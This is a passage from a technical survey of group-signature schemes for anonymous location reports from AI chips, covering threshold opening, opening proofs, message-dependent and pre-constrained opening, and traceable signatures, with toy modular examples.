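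*Fair Traceable Multi-Group Signatures* (Benjumea, Choi and colleagues, 2008) uses a simpler arrangement, in which several "fairness authorities" working under a judge share the power to open signatures. The group's manager admits members but takes no part in opening, because a company that runs a group of its own customers has an interest in knowing who they are. A chip maker could have the same interest. Each authority picks its own secret exponent, and the product of their public values is the encryption key. To open a signature, each authority sends the judge a partial result with a Chaum–Pedersen proof, and the judge combines the results.

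The design needs no dealer, but every authority must take part because the key is the sum of all their secrets. It assumes that none of them drops out. A signature is 1,312 bytes long and takes 21 exponentiations, compared with 656 bytes and 12 exponentiations for a well-known scheme from 2000 that lacks these features. Both sizes assume 1,024-bit moduli, which are now outdated.

### Splitting the issuer as well

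To guard against a dishonest issuer, Gennaro and colleagues divide the issuing key too, which is much harder. The holders must compute the certificate

A = g^(1/(γ+x))

where each of them has only a share of γ, and adding shares gives sums, not inverses. Their solution is to create a shared random number ρ and jointly compute the product τ = ρ · (γ + x). They can reveal τ, because ρ disguises γ. They also publish g^ρ, and raising this to the power 1/τ cancels ρ and leaves A.

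The hard step is multiplying two shared numbers. If the holders just multiplied their shares, the result would lie on a curve of twice the degree, and a 3-of-5 scheme would need all five holders for every certificate. Gennaro and colleagues instead have each pair of participating holders run a short protocol with encrypted numbers, so three holders are still enough. Three participants form three pairs, and each pair runs the protocol twice. If anyone cheats, the protocol stops without producing a certificate.

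Dehez-Clementi and colleagues point to another scheme from 2020, by Camenisch and others, that splits both issuing and opening and allows a different threshold for each. A simpler variant requires every issuer to take part but keeps the flexible threshold for opening. The signature consists of two group elements and three numbers. With the pairing groups assumed earlier, it takes 192 bytes, compared with 336 for the 2004 scheme. The security proof treats the hash function as perfectly random.

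A signature that short has no room for a separate ciphertext like T1, T2 and T3, so the openers presumably have to test it against the registered members one by one. At a millisecond per test, finding one chip among 100,000 would take up to 100 seconds on one processor core. That would be fine for a rare opening, but mass opening would require far more computation.

Splitting the issuer would probably achieve less for chips than splitting the opener. The other issuers would rarely have seen the chip and would have to take the maker's word that it exists, whereas an opener can refuse a request without such outside knowledge. The issuers could at least cap the number of certificates at the number of chips the maker says it has produced.

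### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold makes it easier for corrupt holders to open reports wrongfully, and a high one makes it more likely that a justified opening fails because too few holders respond. Suppose each of five holders is corrupt with probability 5% and unavailable with probability 10%, independently of the others. The binomial formula then gives these figures:

| Holders needed | Wrongful opening possible | Justified opening fails |
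|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

For example, with a threshold of three, wrongful opening requires three, four or five corrupt holders:

10 · 0.05³ · 0.95² + 5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

A wrongful opening is worse than a delayed one because nobody can undo it, whereas the holders can usually try again the next day if one of them is offline. This favours four of five when outages are short, even though three of five looks like a sensible compromise. Permanent loss of shares favours three of five, because losing two shares makes a 4-of-5 key permanently unusable but not a 3-of-5 key. The 5% and 10% rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for holders of this kind.

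The weakest assumption is that the holders fail independently. They might all use the same model of secure hardware, rent servers from the same cloud company, or answer to the same government. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared weakness corrupts all five at once, and that each holder's overall chance of being corrupt is still 5%. With a threshold of three, the chance that a wrongful opening is possible rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Raising the threshold to five barely helps, because the shared weakness still corrupts all five holders 1% of the time. A 1% chance of a shared outage raises the chance that fewer than three holders are available from 0.9% to about 1.6%, with each holder still unavailable 10% of the time.

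The choice of holders can therefore matter more than the choice of t. If three of the five are in one country, its government may be able to compel an opening by itself, and the formula's 0.12% no longer applies. Holders can also collude in secret, and secret sharing provides no way to detect it.

### Refreshing shares and replacing holders

If the 5% is a yearly risk and the shares never change, the overall risk grows each year because an attacker can collect shares one at a time. After five years, the chance that at least three holders have been corrupt at some point is about 8%.

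The holders can counter this by refreshing their shares. Together they generate a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is zero, and each holder adds the parabola's height at its own x to its old share. In the toy example, adding 4x + x² changes the first three shares from 3, 8 and 10 to 8, 9 and 9. Combining the new shares with the same multipliers still gives the secret, since 24 − 27 + 9 = 6. But someone who combined the stolen old shares 3 and 8 with the new share 9 would get −6, which is 5 after adding 11.

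If the holders refresh their shares every year, the attacker has to corrupt three holders within the same year, and the five-year risk falls from 8% to about 0.6%. This assumes that honest holders erase their old shares and that each refresh removes any intruder. The public key stays the same, so the chips don't need an update.

Replacing a holder works in a similar way. Holders 1, 2 and 3 multiply their original shares by 3, −3 and 1, which gives 9, 9 and 10 after reduction. These add up to 28, which reduces to 6. Each of the three then deals its number out to the new set of holders, as in distributed key generation, and each new holder adds up what it receives. The new set can have a different size or threshold. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* warns that re-keying after a change of membership generally takes a lot of work, but it is discussing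 large groups of computers. Three holders dealing to five send only fifteen short messages. Dehez-Clementi and colleagues work with vehicles that come and go, but they leave the question of how to pass shares to newcomers for future work.

A former holder may keep a copy of its share, and nobody can verify that the holder has erased it. Three former holders who kept shares from the same period can still open reports, even after new holders have replaced them. The only remedy is a new opening key. Every chip then needs the new public key, and the old key still opens reports made before the change.

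### Rules other than t-of-n

Some designers may want a particular holder, such as a court, to take part in every opening. The holders can arrange this by writing the secret as a sum. In the toy example, the secret 6 is the remainder when 9 + 8 is divided by 11. The court keeps the 9, and the other four holders share the 8 with a 2-of-4 threshold. An opening then requires the court and two of the other holders.

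Under the same 5% and 10% assumptions as before, requiring the court's share lowers the chance of wrongful opening from 0.12% to 0.07%, but raises the failure rate for justified openings from 0.9% to 10.3%. Nearly all of these failures happen on days when the court is unavailable. If the court lost its share permanently, no report under that key could ever be opened.

Dividing the mandatory part as well makes the scheme less fragile. Suppose three courts share the 9 and three technical bodies share the 8, each with a 2-of-3 threshold. An opening then requires two courts and two technical bodies. Wrongful opening is possible about 0.005% of the time, and justified openings fail 5.5% of the time. Both rates are lower than with a single mandatory court, but the scheme requires six holders instead of five.

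Designers can also give one organisation more weight by giving it two shares. In a 3-of-6 scheme, that organisation needs only one partner, while the others need either its help or three of them acting together. This is easy to set up, but a thief who breaks into that organisation could get two of the three shares needed to recover the key.

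## Proving that an opening names the right chip

Requiring three key holders makes a wrongful opening harder, but the owner of a named chip still can't check the result. Suppose the key holders announce that a forbidden report came from a chip in a certain company's data centre, and the company denies it. Neither the company nor a court can decrypt the report. Publishing the opening key would be the easiest way to convince them, as Sakai and colleagues point out, but it would end the anonymity of every other report under the same key.

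The opener publishes an opening proof together with the chip's name. Anyone can check the proof with the judge algorithm. It takes the report and its signature, the group public key, the named chip's long-term public key and the proof, and outputs "accept" or "reject". It needs no secret key, so the company and the court can each run it and will get the same answer. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025) lists the judge algorithm among the nine standard algorithms of a group signature scheme.

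### Checking the decryption

In the toy example, the opener found that the ciphertext (8, 2) encrypts the certificate 9. To prove this, it publishes the mask, 13, and anyone can confirm that 9 · 13 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. It must also prove that 13 is the right mask. Modulo 23, the opener's public key is 2^6 = 18 and the mask is 8^6 = 13, so it gives a Chaum–Pedersen proof that the same exponent turns 2 into 18 and 8 into 13. The mask and proof don't reveal the exponent or the masks of other reports, so those reports stay anonymous.

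The proof must link the exponent to the public key. If the opener only had to show that some exponent turns 8 into the mask, it could use 5 instead of 6. The mask would then be 8^5, which leaves 16, and the certificate would be 3, because 3 · 16 leaves 2. The full proof rules this out because the same exponent must also turn 2 into the public key, which is 18, and 2^5 leaves 9. Sakai and colleagues found this gap in a published scheme by Furukawa and Imai, where an attacker who has the opening key and two members' keys can take a signature by one of those members and open it to either of them.

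In the 2004 scheme, the opener would publish two masks, h^a and h^b. When three key holders open a report together, they already produce most of the evidence that the opening is correct, because each partial result comes with a Chaum–Pedersen proof. If the holders' verification keys are public, a court can check the six proofs, two from each holder, and combine the partial results itself.

Sakai and colleagues use a pairing instead. Applied to the 2004 scheme, their method would check the first mask, M, by testing whether

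e(u, M) = e(T1, h)

If M is h^a, both sides equal e(u, h)^a. The test needs a pairing that takes both inputs from the same group. BLS12-381 has no such pairing, so a chip scheme built on it would use the Chaum–Pedersen proofs or something like Ghadafi's verification keys.

### Opening soundness

The court now has a certificate and must connect it to a chip. If the chip signed its certificate when it joined, as in Delerablée and Pointcheval's procedure, the opener can include that signature in the proof, so the court doesn't have to trust the issuer's register entry.

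Non-frameability rules out false openings only when the named chip is honest. Sakai and colleagues showed in 2012 that in some schemes, a dishonest member can forge a proof that it signed someone else's message. They call one use of this "proxy confession", where the real signer bribes or intimidates another member into taking the blame. A data-centre operator whose chip had reported a violation could have a shell company with one old GPU confess to the violation.

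The attack is very easy in the full version of Jens Groth's 2007 scheme. Each signature contains a fresh one-time public key, and the opening proof is a number that the signer computed from this key and its own secret. The judge checks only that the number matches the named member's public key. Any other member can take the one-time key from the signature, compute such a number with its own secret, and pass the check.

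A scheme has opening soundness if nobody can produce one valid signature and two accepted proofs that name different signers, even with the issuing key, the opening key and every member's key. In a weaker version, the attacker has only one member's key and tries to claim an honest member's signature.

To repair Groth's scheme, Sakai and colleagues have the opener also publish two masks. The masks and the ciphertext allow only one value for the number in the proof, and this value fits only one member's public key. The signatures don't change, so a chip scheme would need the extra data only for the rare reports that are opened.

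A scheme by Bichsel and others fails in another way. Its openings include the member's long-term signature on a value from the joining procedure. A dishonest member who has seen a genuine opening can replace that signature with their own on the same value, and the judge accepts it. A chip register might have the same weakness. Once an opening had revealed a certificate, a second chip could sign that certificate with its own long-term key and claim to own it. The 2004 construction by Bellare and colleagues avoids this because members encrypt their identity number along with the certificate, so decryption itself identifies the member.

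Bootle and colleagues call this property "tracing soundness". Earlier definitions of tracing soundness and non-frameability assumed that the authorities had generated their keys honestly, but theirs let the attacker choose the keys of both the issuer and the opener. If a scheme meets these stronger definitions, an accused company doesn't have to ask whether the key holders created the opening key honestly. Some existing schemes may meet only the weaker definitions.

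### Proving that a chip did not sign

Sometimes investigators only want to know whether one particular chip sent a report. An ordinary opening would identify the real sender, which may have nothing to do with the case. *Group Signature with Deniability* (Ishida, Emura and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with a proof that a given member did not sign. *Lattice-Based Group Signatures* (2018) adds such a proof to a scheme for groups that members can join and leave, and requires that nobody can produce both an accepted opening and an accepted denial for the same member and signature.

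The toy numbers show one general way to clear a suspected chip without revealing the real sender. Suppose the suspect's certificate is 3. The opener divides the ciphertext's second number, 2, by this certificate and gets 16. If the suspect had signed, the result would equal the mask, 13, and dividing it by the mask would give 1. Instead, dividing 16 by 13 gives 3. The opener can't publish this 3, because multiplying it by the suspect's certificate gives 9, the real sender's certificate. To hide the 3, the opener raises it to a secret random power, say 4, and publishes the result, 12, with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. Since 12 isn't 1, the suspect is cleared.

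An accused owner could ask for such a proof, but each denial makes the other owners less anonymous by removing one chip from the list of possible senders. A total of 99,999 denials would identify the sender as surely as an opening. The key holders should therefore treat every denial as a use of the opening key.

### When issuer and opener share no trusted register

The classical definitions assume particular relationships of trust and a register of members. For AI chips, the issuer would probably be a company that treats its customer list as a trade secret, and some key holders might be in countries that distrust the company. The company might give the key holders only the register entries they ask for, and they would have no independent way to check those entries.

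Krenn and colleagues, in the October 2026 revision of their paper, analyze which guarantees remain when the issuer and the opener may each be dishonest and no trusted register connects them. If the issuer is dishonest and the opener honest, the natural version of traceability guarantees only that every valid signature has an opening that the judge accepts. The member named in that opening may never have joined properly, so inspectors acting on a correct opening could end up looking for a chip that was never made.

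A dishonest opener causes a similar problem even if the issuer is honest. Krenn and colleagues prove this by constructing a scheme that satisfies the classical definitions but lets a malicious opener make valid signatures that belong to no admitted member. In a simpler, invented example, a back door added to a good scheme for the 100,000 chips makes verifiers also accept reports signed with the opening key. These reports open to a nonexistent chip number 100,001, with a proof that the judge accepts. Every valid report can still be opened and no honest chip is framed, but three corrupt key holders could fabricate violations and use them to justify more openings.

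Krenn and colleagues therefore add three properties:

| Property | Requirement | What could happen to chips without it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate-unforgeability | Every valid signature depends on a certificate that the issuer granted | Key holders fabricate reports from chips that were never admitted |
| Key-unforgeability | Signing requires the member's own signing key | Someone who has copied a chip's certificate signs without its key |
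| Opening-unforgeability | No accepted opening names an identity that the issuer never admitted | Key holders attribute a report to an invented serial number |

The three properties are logically independent, so a scheme can have any two and lack the third. The first version of the paper, by Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025), also considers a model where the issuer and opener keep no records and reuse their keys across groups. It shows that in this model, no seven of eight properties, including these three, together imply the eighth. A designer therefore can't assume that an older scheme proved secure under the classical definitions has the new properties. Krenn and colleagues give a construction that satisfies all the classical and added properties under mild assumptions. It seems reasonable to require the full set for a chip scheme whose key holders don't trust the maker's register.

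Bootle and colleagues found that in several schemes with revocation lists, a new member can sign for a period before it joined, because its certificate isn't tied to the time of issue. An opening could then attribute a March report to a chip that the issuer admitted in June. The random number that a verifier supplies for each report would normally prevent back-dating, unless the verifier is helping the chip. Back-dating would be prevented even then if the certificate included the joining date and the chip had to prove in zero knowledge that this date is earlier than the report's.

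### Who makes the chip's signing key

If the maker generates the chip's private key in the factory and signs a report with it, the opening proof will be just as convincing as for a genuine report. The chip therefore has to make at least part of the key itself, as in Delerablée and Pointcheval's procedure. In the scheme by Bichsel and others, the two sides create one secret together:

1. The chip picks a secret number, say 4, and sends 2^4 = 16.
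2. The issuer picks another, say 5, and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip adds them and uses 9 as its secret. The issuer multiplies 16 by 2^5 and gets 6, the public value that matches 9.

The issuer knows 5 and 6 but not 9. With realistic numbers it couldn't work out the secret, and the chip can't choose the secret alone.

This protects the chip only if its half is random. The maker designs the random number generator and writes the firmware, so it could make the chip choose numbers that the maker can predict. The buyer might prevent this problem by contributing a third number when the chip first starts up. The maker would then not know the sum even if it could predict the chip's number. This remedy is an extrapolation from the joining protocols and not a published design for AI chips.

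A maker that kept a copy of a chip's fused long-term key could also cheat without learning the chip's signing key. It could run the joining procedure again in the chip's name with its own signing key, and the new register entry would look valid. An owner could protect itself by keeping a signed copy of the certificate its chip received on joining. If an opening later produced a different certificate for the same chip, the owner would have evidence of a second enrolment, which the maker would have to explain.

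Non-frameability can also help the accusers. Cao and Emura (2026), in *Another Look at Non-Frameability in Group Signatures for Anonymous Auctions*, consider a winning bidder who denies having bid and accuses the organiser of forgery. If the scheme is non-frameable, even the issuer and the opener together can't forge a member's signature, so the excuse fails. A company whose chip had reported a violation might well try the same excuse. In the basic 2004 scheme it would be hard to refute, because the issuer holds a copy of every chip's key.

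### What a stolen key does to an opening

An opening proof shows that someone used the named chip's key. This is strong evidence that the chip itself produced the signature only if the key never left the chip, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial hardware more than once.

Even when few keys are stolen, a large share of openings can name the wrong chip. Suppose thieves have extracted the keys of 10 of the 100,000 chips and use each to send one false report of a violation, while 40 other chips break the rules and report it. If the key holders open all 50 reports, one opening in five names the wrong chip, although only one key in 10,000 was stolen. False reports are concentrated among the opened ones because thieves who want to frame an owner will send reports that trigger an opening. An opening is therefore a good reason to inspect a chip, but fairly weak grounds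 for penalising its owner without other evidence.

Without opening soundness, a theft also affects old reports. Sakai and colleagues note that a thief could use the stolen key to "prove" that its original owner signed messages that other members had signed long before. Opening soundness limits the thief to making new signatures. In forward-secure schemes, such as the one in Mohammadali and AlTawy's *Efficient Dynamic Group Signatures with Forward Security* (2026), the signer also regularly updates its key and erases the old one, so a thief can't use today's key to sign for an earlier period.

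The hourly basename could help to detect copies of a key. If the real chip and a thief both report with the same key in the same hour, the verifier can link their reports and knows that something is wrong before anyone opens them. The thief could avoid this by blocking the real chip's reports, which is easiest for the data centre's operator. An inspector who finds the chip can have it sign a fresh report. A valid signature would show that the key is still in the chip, but it would not rule out copies elsewhere.

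## Limiting by cryptography which reports can be opened

An opening proof shows that the opener named the right chip, but not that the opener had any reason to open the report. Three key holders acting together can still open any report. Cryptographers have designed several kinds of group signature in which the opening key works only on some reports, so anonymity depends less on the key holders' restraint.

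### Tokens for particular messages

Sakai and others proposed message-dependent opening in 2012, and Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2019) described it in full in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening*. The method adds a second authority, the admitter, alongside the opener, each with its own secret key. Members sign without contacting either authority. If the admitter decides a message is a problem, it uses its key to make a token for that message. The opener needs both its own key and the token to identify a signer, and the token works only for signatures on exactly that message.

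The admitter never learns who signed. As Ohara, Sakai and colleagues (2013) note in *A Group Signature Scheme with Unbounded Message-Dependent Opening*, it can publish its token for a message, and the opener can then open every signature on that message without asking again. With a threshold, the key holders have to cooperate on each signature instead. Emura and colleagues give the example of an automated car park where customers sign the date when they enter. If someone is murdered there, a single token lets the opener identify everyone who came in that day. An admitter that expects to issue no more tokens can erase its key, so that nobody can make new tokens, though the old ones will still work.

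The security definitions use two versions of the anonymity game. In the first, the attacker has the opening key, every member's signing key and tokens for any other messages it chooses. In the second, the attacker has the admitter's key and can see other signatures opened. Neither version covers an opener and an admitter who collude, because together they can open every signature.

### Why the tokens need identity-based encryption

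In the toy ElGamal example, the chip multiplied its certificate, 9, by the mask 13 and sent the remainder, 2. With message-dependent opening, the chip would also multiply the result by a second random mask, say 3, and send 6. The opener can remove the 13, but this leaves 4 instead of 9. To get the certificate, the opener also needs the 3, which the chip has encrypted so that it can be decrypted only with the token for the chip's message.

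Identity-based encryption suits this purpose because any string, such as an email address, can serve as a public key, and a central authority with a master key can compute the matching secret key later. Here the string is the message, the central authority is the admitter, and the token is the secret key for that message. With ordinary public-key encryption, someone would have to create and publish a separate key pair for every possible message.

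Ohara and colleagues add this to the 2004 scheme by Boneh and others. The admitter has a secret number ζ and publishes y = g^ζ. The chip picks random numbers η and ρ, uses g^η as the second mask, and adds two values to its signature:

- T5 = g^ρ
- T6 = e(y, H(M))^ρ / e(g, g)^η

H(M) is the message hashed to a group element, and the token is H(M)^ζ. The opener pairs T5 with the token to get e(y, H(M))^ρ and divides this out of T6. It can then cancel the second mask to get e(A, g), which it looks up in a list of registered members. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the signer built all the parts correctly.

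Emura and colleagues also show that any secure scheme of this kind can serve as identity-based encryption. Their construction uses a group with two members and publishes the opening key and both signing keys, so that only the admitter's key is secret. Anyone can then send Bob a bit by signing his email address, as the first member for a 0 or as the second for a 1. Bob gets the token for his address from the admitter and opens the signature to read the bit. Nobody without the token can tell which member signed. Cryptographers have proved that no general method can build identity-based encryption from ordinary public-key encryption used as a black box, so a designer of message-dependent opening almost certainly needs identity-based encryption.

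A signature in Ohara and colleagues' scheme takes 3,630 bits, or about 454 bytes, compared with 75,820 bits in the earlier scheme by Sakai and others. The earlier scheme also fixed the maximum number of tokens at setup. Both sizes assume a security level that is now too low. With the pairing groups assumed earlier, the shorter signature would take about 1.1 kilobytes, so the fleet would produce about a terabyte a year. The security proof for Ohara and colleagues' scheme treats the hash functions as perfectly random. Libert and Joye avoid that assumption in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model* and still allow unlimited tokens, but their signatures take 68 kilobytes for a group of a million members.

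A bigger obstacle for chips is that Emura and colleagues' definitions assume an honest setup in which one procedure generates every key, including the members' signing keys. As with the basic 2004 scheme, designers would have to add a joining protocol so that the chip maker can't forge reports.

### Forging and checking tokens

The token for a date resembles the value that a time server publishes in timed-release encryption, where the recipient of a message can decrypt it only after a set time. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening Directly Imply Timed-Release Encryption* (Imura and Emura, 2025) builds timed-release encryption directly from any message-dependent scheme. Each ciphertext is a group signature, so anyone can verify it before the release time, which timed-release schemes don't usually allow. Cryptographers could already build timed-release encryption from identity-based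 encryption, so the result doesn't make anything newly possible.

In the same paper, Imura and Emura also prove that if a scheme protects anonymity against the opener, nobody can forge a token, even with the opener's secret key. This result matters more for chips than the first because it means corrupt key holders couldn't get around the admitter by making tokens themselves.

An outsider may also want to know what a token covers. In Ohara and colleagues' scheme, anyone can check a token t by testing whether

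e(t, g) = e(H(M), y)

A token can be treated as the admitter's signature on the message. Testing whether a token will work for opening normally takes the opener's secret key, and earlier papers had not defined what it means to verify this publicly. Watanabe and Emura (2026) define public verifiability in *On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* and relate it to the signature check. They show that Ohara and colleagues' scheme, Libert and Joye's scheme, and a third based on lattice problems, which researchers expect to resist quantum computers, all meet the definition. An admitter can thus prove that it made a token honestly. The check can't detect a token that the admitter secretly passed to the opener, which is a reason to record tokens and warrants on a public ledger.

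### A token for chips outside the licensed region

Suppose all 100,000 chips are licensed for the same ten countries and send a report every hour. Each report has a condition field with the date and either "inside" or "outside". On 8 December 2026, 40 chips are outside those countries all day, so they send 960 reports with the field "outside, 8 December 2026". The admitter publishes one token for this field, and any three key holders can then open those reports. Opening the 40 reports from a single hour is enough to identify all 40 chips. The day's other 2,399,040 reports stay closed even if all five key holders collude, provided the admitter issues no token for them. If the field had no date, the same token would let three key holders open every "outside" report, past or future.

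The example works only if the token applies to the condition field alone. A real report also includes the time and a fresh random number from the verifier, so no two reports are identical. If the whole report were the message, the admitter would have to issue a separate token for each of the 960 reports instead of covering the whole class with one decision. The admitter would in effect become a sixth key holder whose consent is mandatory.

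Ohara and colleagues' scheme uses the message in two places, and one way to fix this is to give each a different input. The chip would compute H(M) from the condition field alone, and use the whole report in the hash that makes the proof a signature. The verifier computes H(M) from the field it can see, so the chip can't show one field and encrypt under another. This is an extrapolation, and someone would have to check that the security proof still holds.

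A harder problem is that a smuggler could modify a chip's firmware so that it always writes "inside". If the verifier noticed that the chip's replies took too long for it to be in any of the ten countries, the key holders could open that one report under an ordinary group signature. Here they could not open it without also opening the reports of all the honest chips, because they would need a token for "inside, 8 December 2026", which works on all of them.

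The verifier could write part of the field itself, for example by requiring the chip to sign the words "delay check failed". But modified firmware might refuse to sign them, and a dishonest verifier could mark every chip as failed so that all the reports could be opened. The admitter would then have to examine the verifier's measurements before issuing a token.

*Bifurcated Signatures*, by Libert, Nguyen and colleagues, replaces the exact match with a public rule, which the signer applies to the message, its own identity and a secret input. If the rule makes the signature traceable, the signer encrypts its identity for the tracing authority. Otherwise, it encrypts a zero. The signer then proves in zero knowledge that it followed the rule, without revealing which of the two it encrypted. In one of the paper's examples, authorities can trace only payments above a certain amount between two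 particular countries.

For chips, the rule could ignore the random number and compare a hidden location with each chip's own licence. Different chips could then have different licensed regions, and no report would have to state its location publicly. Nobody can open a report that contains only the encrypted zero, even with all the authorities' keys. But the proof guarantees only that the chip applied the rule correctly to the location it supplied, so the proof is valid even if that location is false. Libert and colleagues describe their lattice-based version as only a first demonstration that such schemes are possible. Their pairing-based version is more efficient but handles simpler rules.

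### Letting the signer choose the opener

In designated traceability, each signer decides who can open its signature. Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa (2023), in *Group Signatures with Designated Traceability over Openers’ Attributes*, give each opener a set of attributes. The signer attaches a formula, such as "head of sales or head of purchasing", and only an opener whose attributes satisfy it can identify the signer. The scheme uses attribute-based encryption instead of the usual public-key encryption, so a key decrypts a ciphertext only if the key's attributes satisfy the attached formula.

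A chip could use a formula to choose an export regulator in a particular country. But the formula "regulator and court" would require one opener with both attributes, because the encryption prevents two openers from pooling theirs. Designers who want a regulator and a court to consent jointly still need a threshold.

Letting the signer choose is also risky when its owner may be breaking the rules, since the owner could pick a friendly opener or a formula that nobody satisfies. The formula is visible, so the verifier could reject any that isn't on an approved list, but the chip would then have little choice.

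This scheme adds a group manager, who creates the openers' keys and can open every signature with a master key. Designated traceability therefore limits each opener but not the group manager. *Efficient Group Signatures with Designated Traceability over Openers' Attributes from Lattices* (Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa, 2025) presents the first lattice-based version with full anonymity. This version may suit reports that have to stay anonymous for decades, but it is still meant to let the signer choose among openers.

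### Fixing the openable reports in advance

Pre-constrained group signatures build the list of openable messages into the group's public key. In *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*, Bartusek, Garg and colleagues designed them for encrypted messaging. The service provider can identify who first sent an image on a list of known child abuse material, but not who sent anything else. An outside organisation must authorise the list, and users can verify this from the public key without seeing the list.

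Bartusek and colleagues adapt a method from Apple. In a toy version modulo 23, the opener has the secret 6 and publishes 2^6 = 18. Suppose the hash of "outside" is 3 and the hash of "inside" is 4. Only "outside" is on the list, so the opener also publishes 3^6 = 16. A chip whose condition field has the hash h picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and computes

- Q = 2^4 · h^2
- S = 18^4 · 16^2 = 12

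The chip sends Q and encrypts its identity using S as the key. If the field is "outside", Q is 6, and the opener computes 6^6 = 12, which is the right key. If the field is "inside", Q is 3, and the opener computes 3^6 = 16, which is the wrong key. With numbers of realistic size, the opener cannot find S when the field is "inside". The chip also proves in zero knowledge that it encrypted its real identity in this way.

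Bartusek and colleagues contrast their scheme with message-dependent opening, where the two authorities can agree to open everything at any time. In their scheme, this is possible only if the opener and the outside organisation are both corrupt while the opener is creating the keys. If several organisations must approve the list, all of them would have to be corrupt then. This gives a stronger guarantee to operators who expect governments to pressure the authorities later.

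The drawback is that the list is hard to change. Bartusek and colleagues' simplest method is to repeat the setup and send out a new public key, which would mean updating every chip in the fleet. Suppose a government withdraws a country from the licence in June. If the condition field named the country, an admitter could issue tokens for reports sent from there in May, but a new pre-constrained key couldn't open them. Chip owners might well welcome this protection against retroactive rules, but it also protects a chip that falsely writes "inside", since no later decision can make its old reports openable.

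A signature takes about 3.5 kilobytes, so the fleet would produce about three terabytes of signatures a year. Signing and checking each take tens of milliseconds. Bartusek and colleagues' system also has to hide the list and match altered copies of images, which exposes it to deliberately created false matches. Chips would need neither feature if the list contained a few public phrases, so a simpler and smaller scheme might be enough.

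### Waiting for several offences

A chip might report "outside" once because of a faulty location measurement, so it may be better to require several such reports before identifying it. *k-Anonymous Group Signatures* (Banerjee, Bozhko and Rupp, 2025) studies schemes that keep a signer anonymous for up to k signatures. A limit that counts every signature would be useless for a chip that reports every hour, but the paper also extends Bartusek and colleagues' idea to a threshold version, in which a sender stays anonymous until recipients have reported k distinct forbidden items.

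Shamir's parabola illustrates this, though the actual constructions may differ. Suppose each chip has its own secret parabola, whose height at x = 0 is the chip's identity. Each kind of offence has its own fixed x, and a report of that offence reveals the parabola's height there. Reports of three different offences determine the parabola and therefore the identity, but repeated reports of one offence give only the same point.

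The hard part is finding the points that belong together. With no links between reports, 960 "outside" reports give about 147 million possible sets of three, and a whole day's 2.4 million reports give about 2 × 10^18. Earlier schemes either have this problem or require signers to keep a record of past interactions. Banerjee and colleagues' main scheme needs no such record, and its tracing work grows only with the number of signatures plus k, but signatures are no longer unlinkable. Their other scheme keeps signatures unlinkable, but its tracing work grows with the square of the number of signatures. Whether one scheme can combine unlinkable signatures, fast tracing and signers without records is an open problem.

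Linkable reports from chips would reveal much of what named reports reveal. Designers would also have to decide what makes two offences distinct. If the condition field includes the date, a chip's three days abroad count as three offences. If it includes the hour, a measurement error that lasts three hours is enough to identify an innocent owner's chip. If it includes neither, a whole year abroad counts as only one offence.

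*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) keeps ordinary messages unlinkable by having committees count offences. The system is for federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. After a confirmed fault, a first committee reveals a code that links the fault to others by the same participant, but doesn't reveal the participant's name. Once a public log shows the required number of linked faults, a second committee can help identify the participant. The public part of a submission is 608 bytes, and each of the two opening stages takes under 4.3 milliseconds.

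A similar arrangement for chips would let investigators see that the same unidentified chip had reported "outside" on three different days before anyone named it. But the limit would depend on people, so if enough members of both committees colluded and the issuer gave them access to its register, they could ignore the count and name a chip after a single report.

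## Opening one report or tracing a chip's whole history

VeilFL separates linking, which shows only that two reports came from the same chip, from opening, which names the chip behind one report. Investigators may also want a third power, tracing, which finds every report from a chip they have already singled out.

With an ordinary group signature, tracing one chip means opening every chip's reports. Traceable signatures, which Kiayias and colleagues introduced in 2004, avoid this.

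### The tag in every report

Each report has an extra pair of numbers, the tag, that only someone with the chip's tracing key can recognise. In the 2004 scheme, a single group manager admits members and opens signatures. Applied to chips, it would work like this:

1. When a chip joins, it runs a protocol with the manager that gives it a random secret number x′, which the manager never learns. The manager picks a second number, x, and issues a certificate that covers both. It sends x to the chip and keeps a copy as the tracing key.
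2. For each report, the chip picks a random number k and adds the tag T5 = g^k and T4 = g^(xk). The zero-knowledge proof in the signature shows that the tag and the certificate contain the same x, so the chip can't attach a useless tag.
3. To have the chip traced, the manager looks up x and gives it to tracing agents.
4. For each report, an agent checks whether T5^x = T4. If so, the report came from that chip.

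In the toy numbers, suppose the tracing key is 7. With k = 3, the chip sends T5 = 8 and T4 = 12, because 8^7 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. An hour later it picks k = 5 and sends 9 and 4. The two tags look unrelated to an outsider, but an agent who knows the key can check that 9^7 leaves a remainder of 4, so both reports match the key. A chip with the tracing key 4 that also picked k = 3 would send 8 and 2. The agent's test would then fail, showing only that some other chip sent the report.

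Each test is independent, so many agents can work in parallel on different parts of the archive, and nobody has to collect all the reports in one place. The agents can't forge reports, because signing also requires x′.

The tag has to be different in each signature. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Signatures from Lattices*, found that an earlier lattice-based scheme computed the tag from the member's secret alone, so all of a member's signatures had the same tag and anyone could link them. Their own scheme adds fresh randomness to each tag and is the first traceable signature scheme with complete security against quantum computers.

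Even with a well-designed tag, a thief who extracts a chip's keys can find all its old reports, because the keys include x, which the chip needs to sign. The 2003 definition of anonymity for group signatures requires reports to stay anonymous even after such a theft. Tran and colleagues cite a result suggesting that traceable signatures may be unable to meet that stronger definition.

### Linking without naming

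A small change to the tag lets a scheme link signatures instead of tracing them. *Traceable Signature with Stepping Capabilities* (Blazy and Pointcheval, 2012) uses the tag g^(1/(z+y)), where y is the member's secret. In its traceable scheme, z is a fresh random number for each signature. In its list signature scheme, z is the number of the current time period, so a member who signs twice in one period produces the same tag twice.

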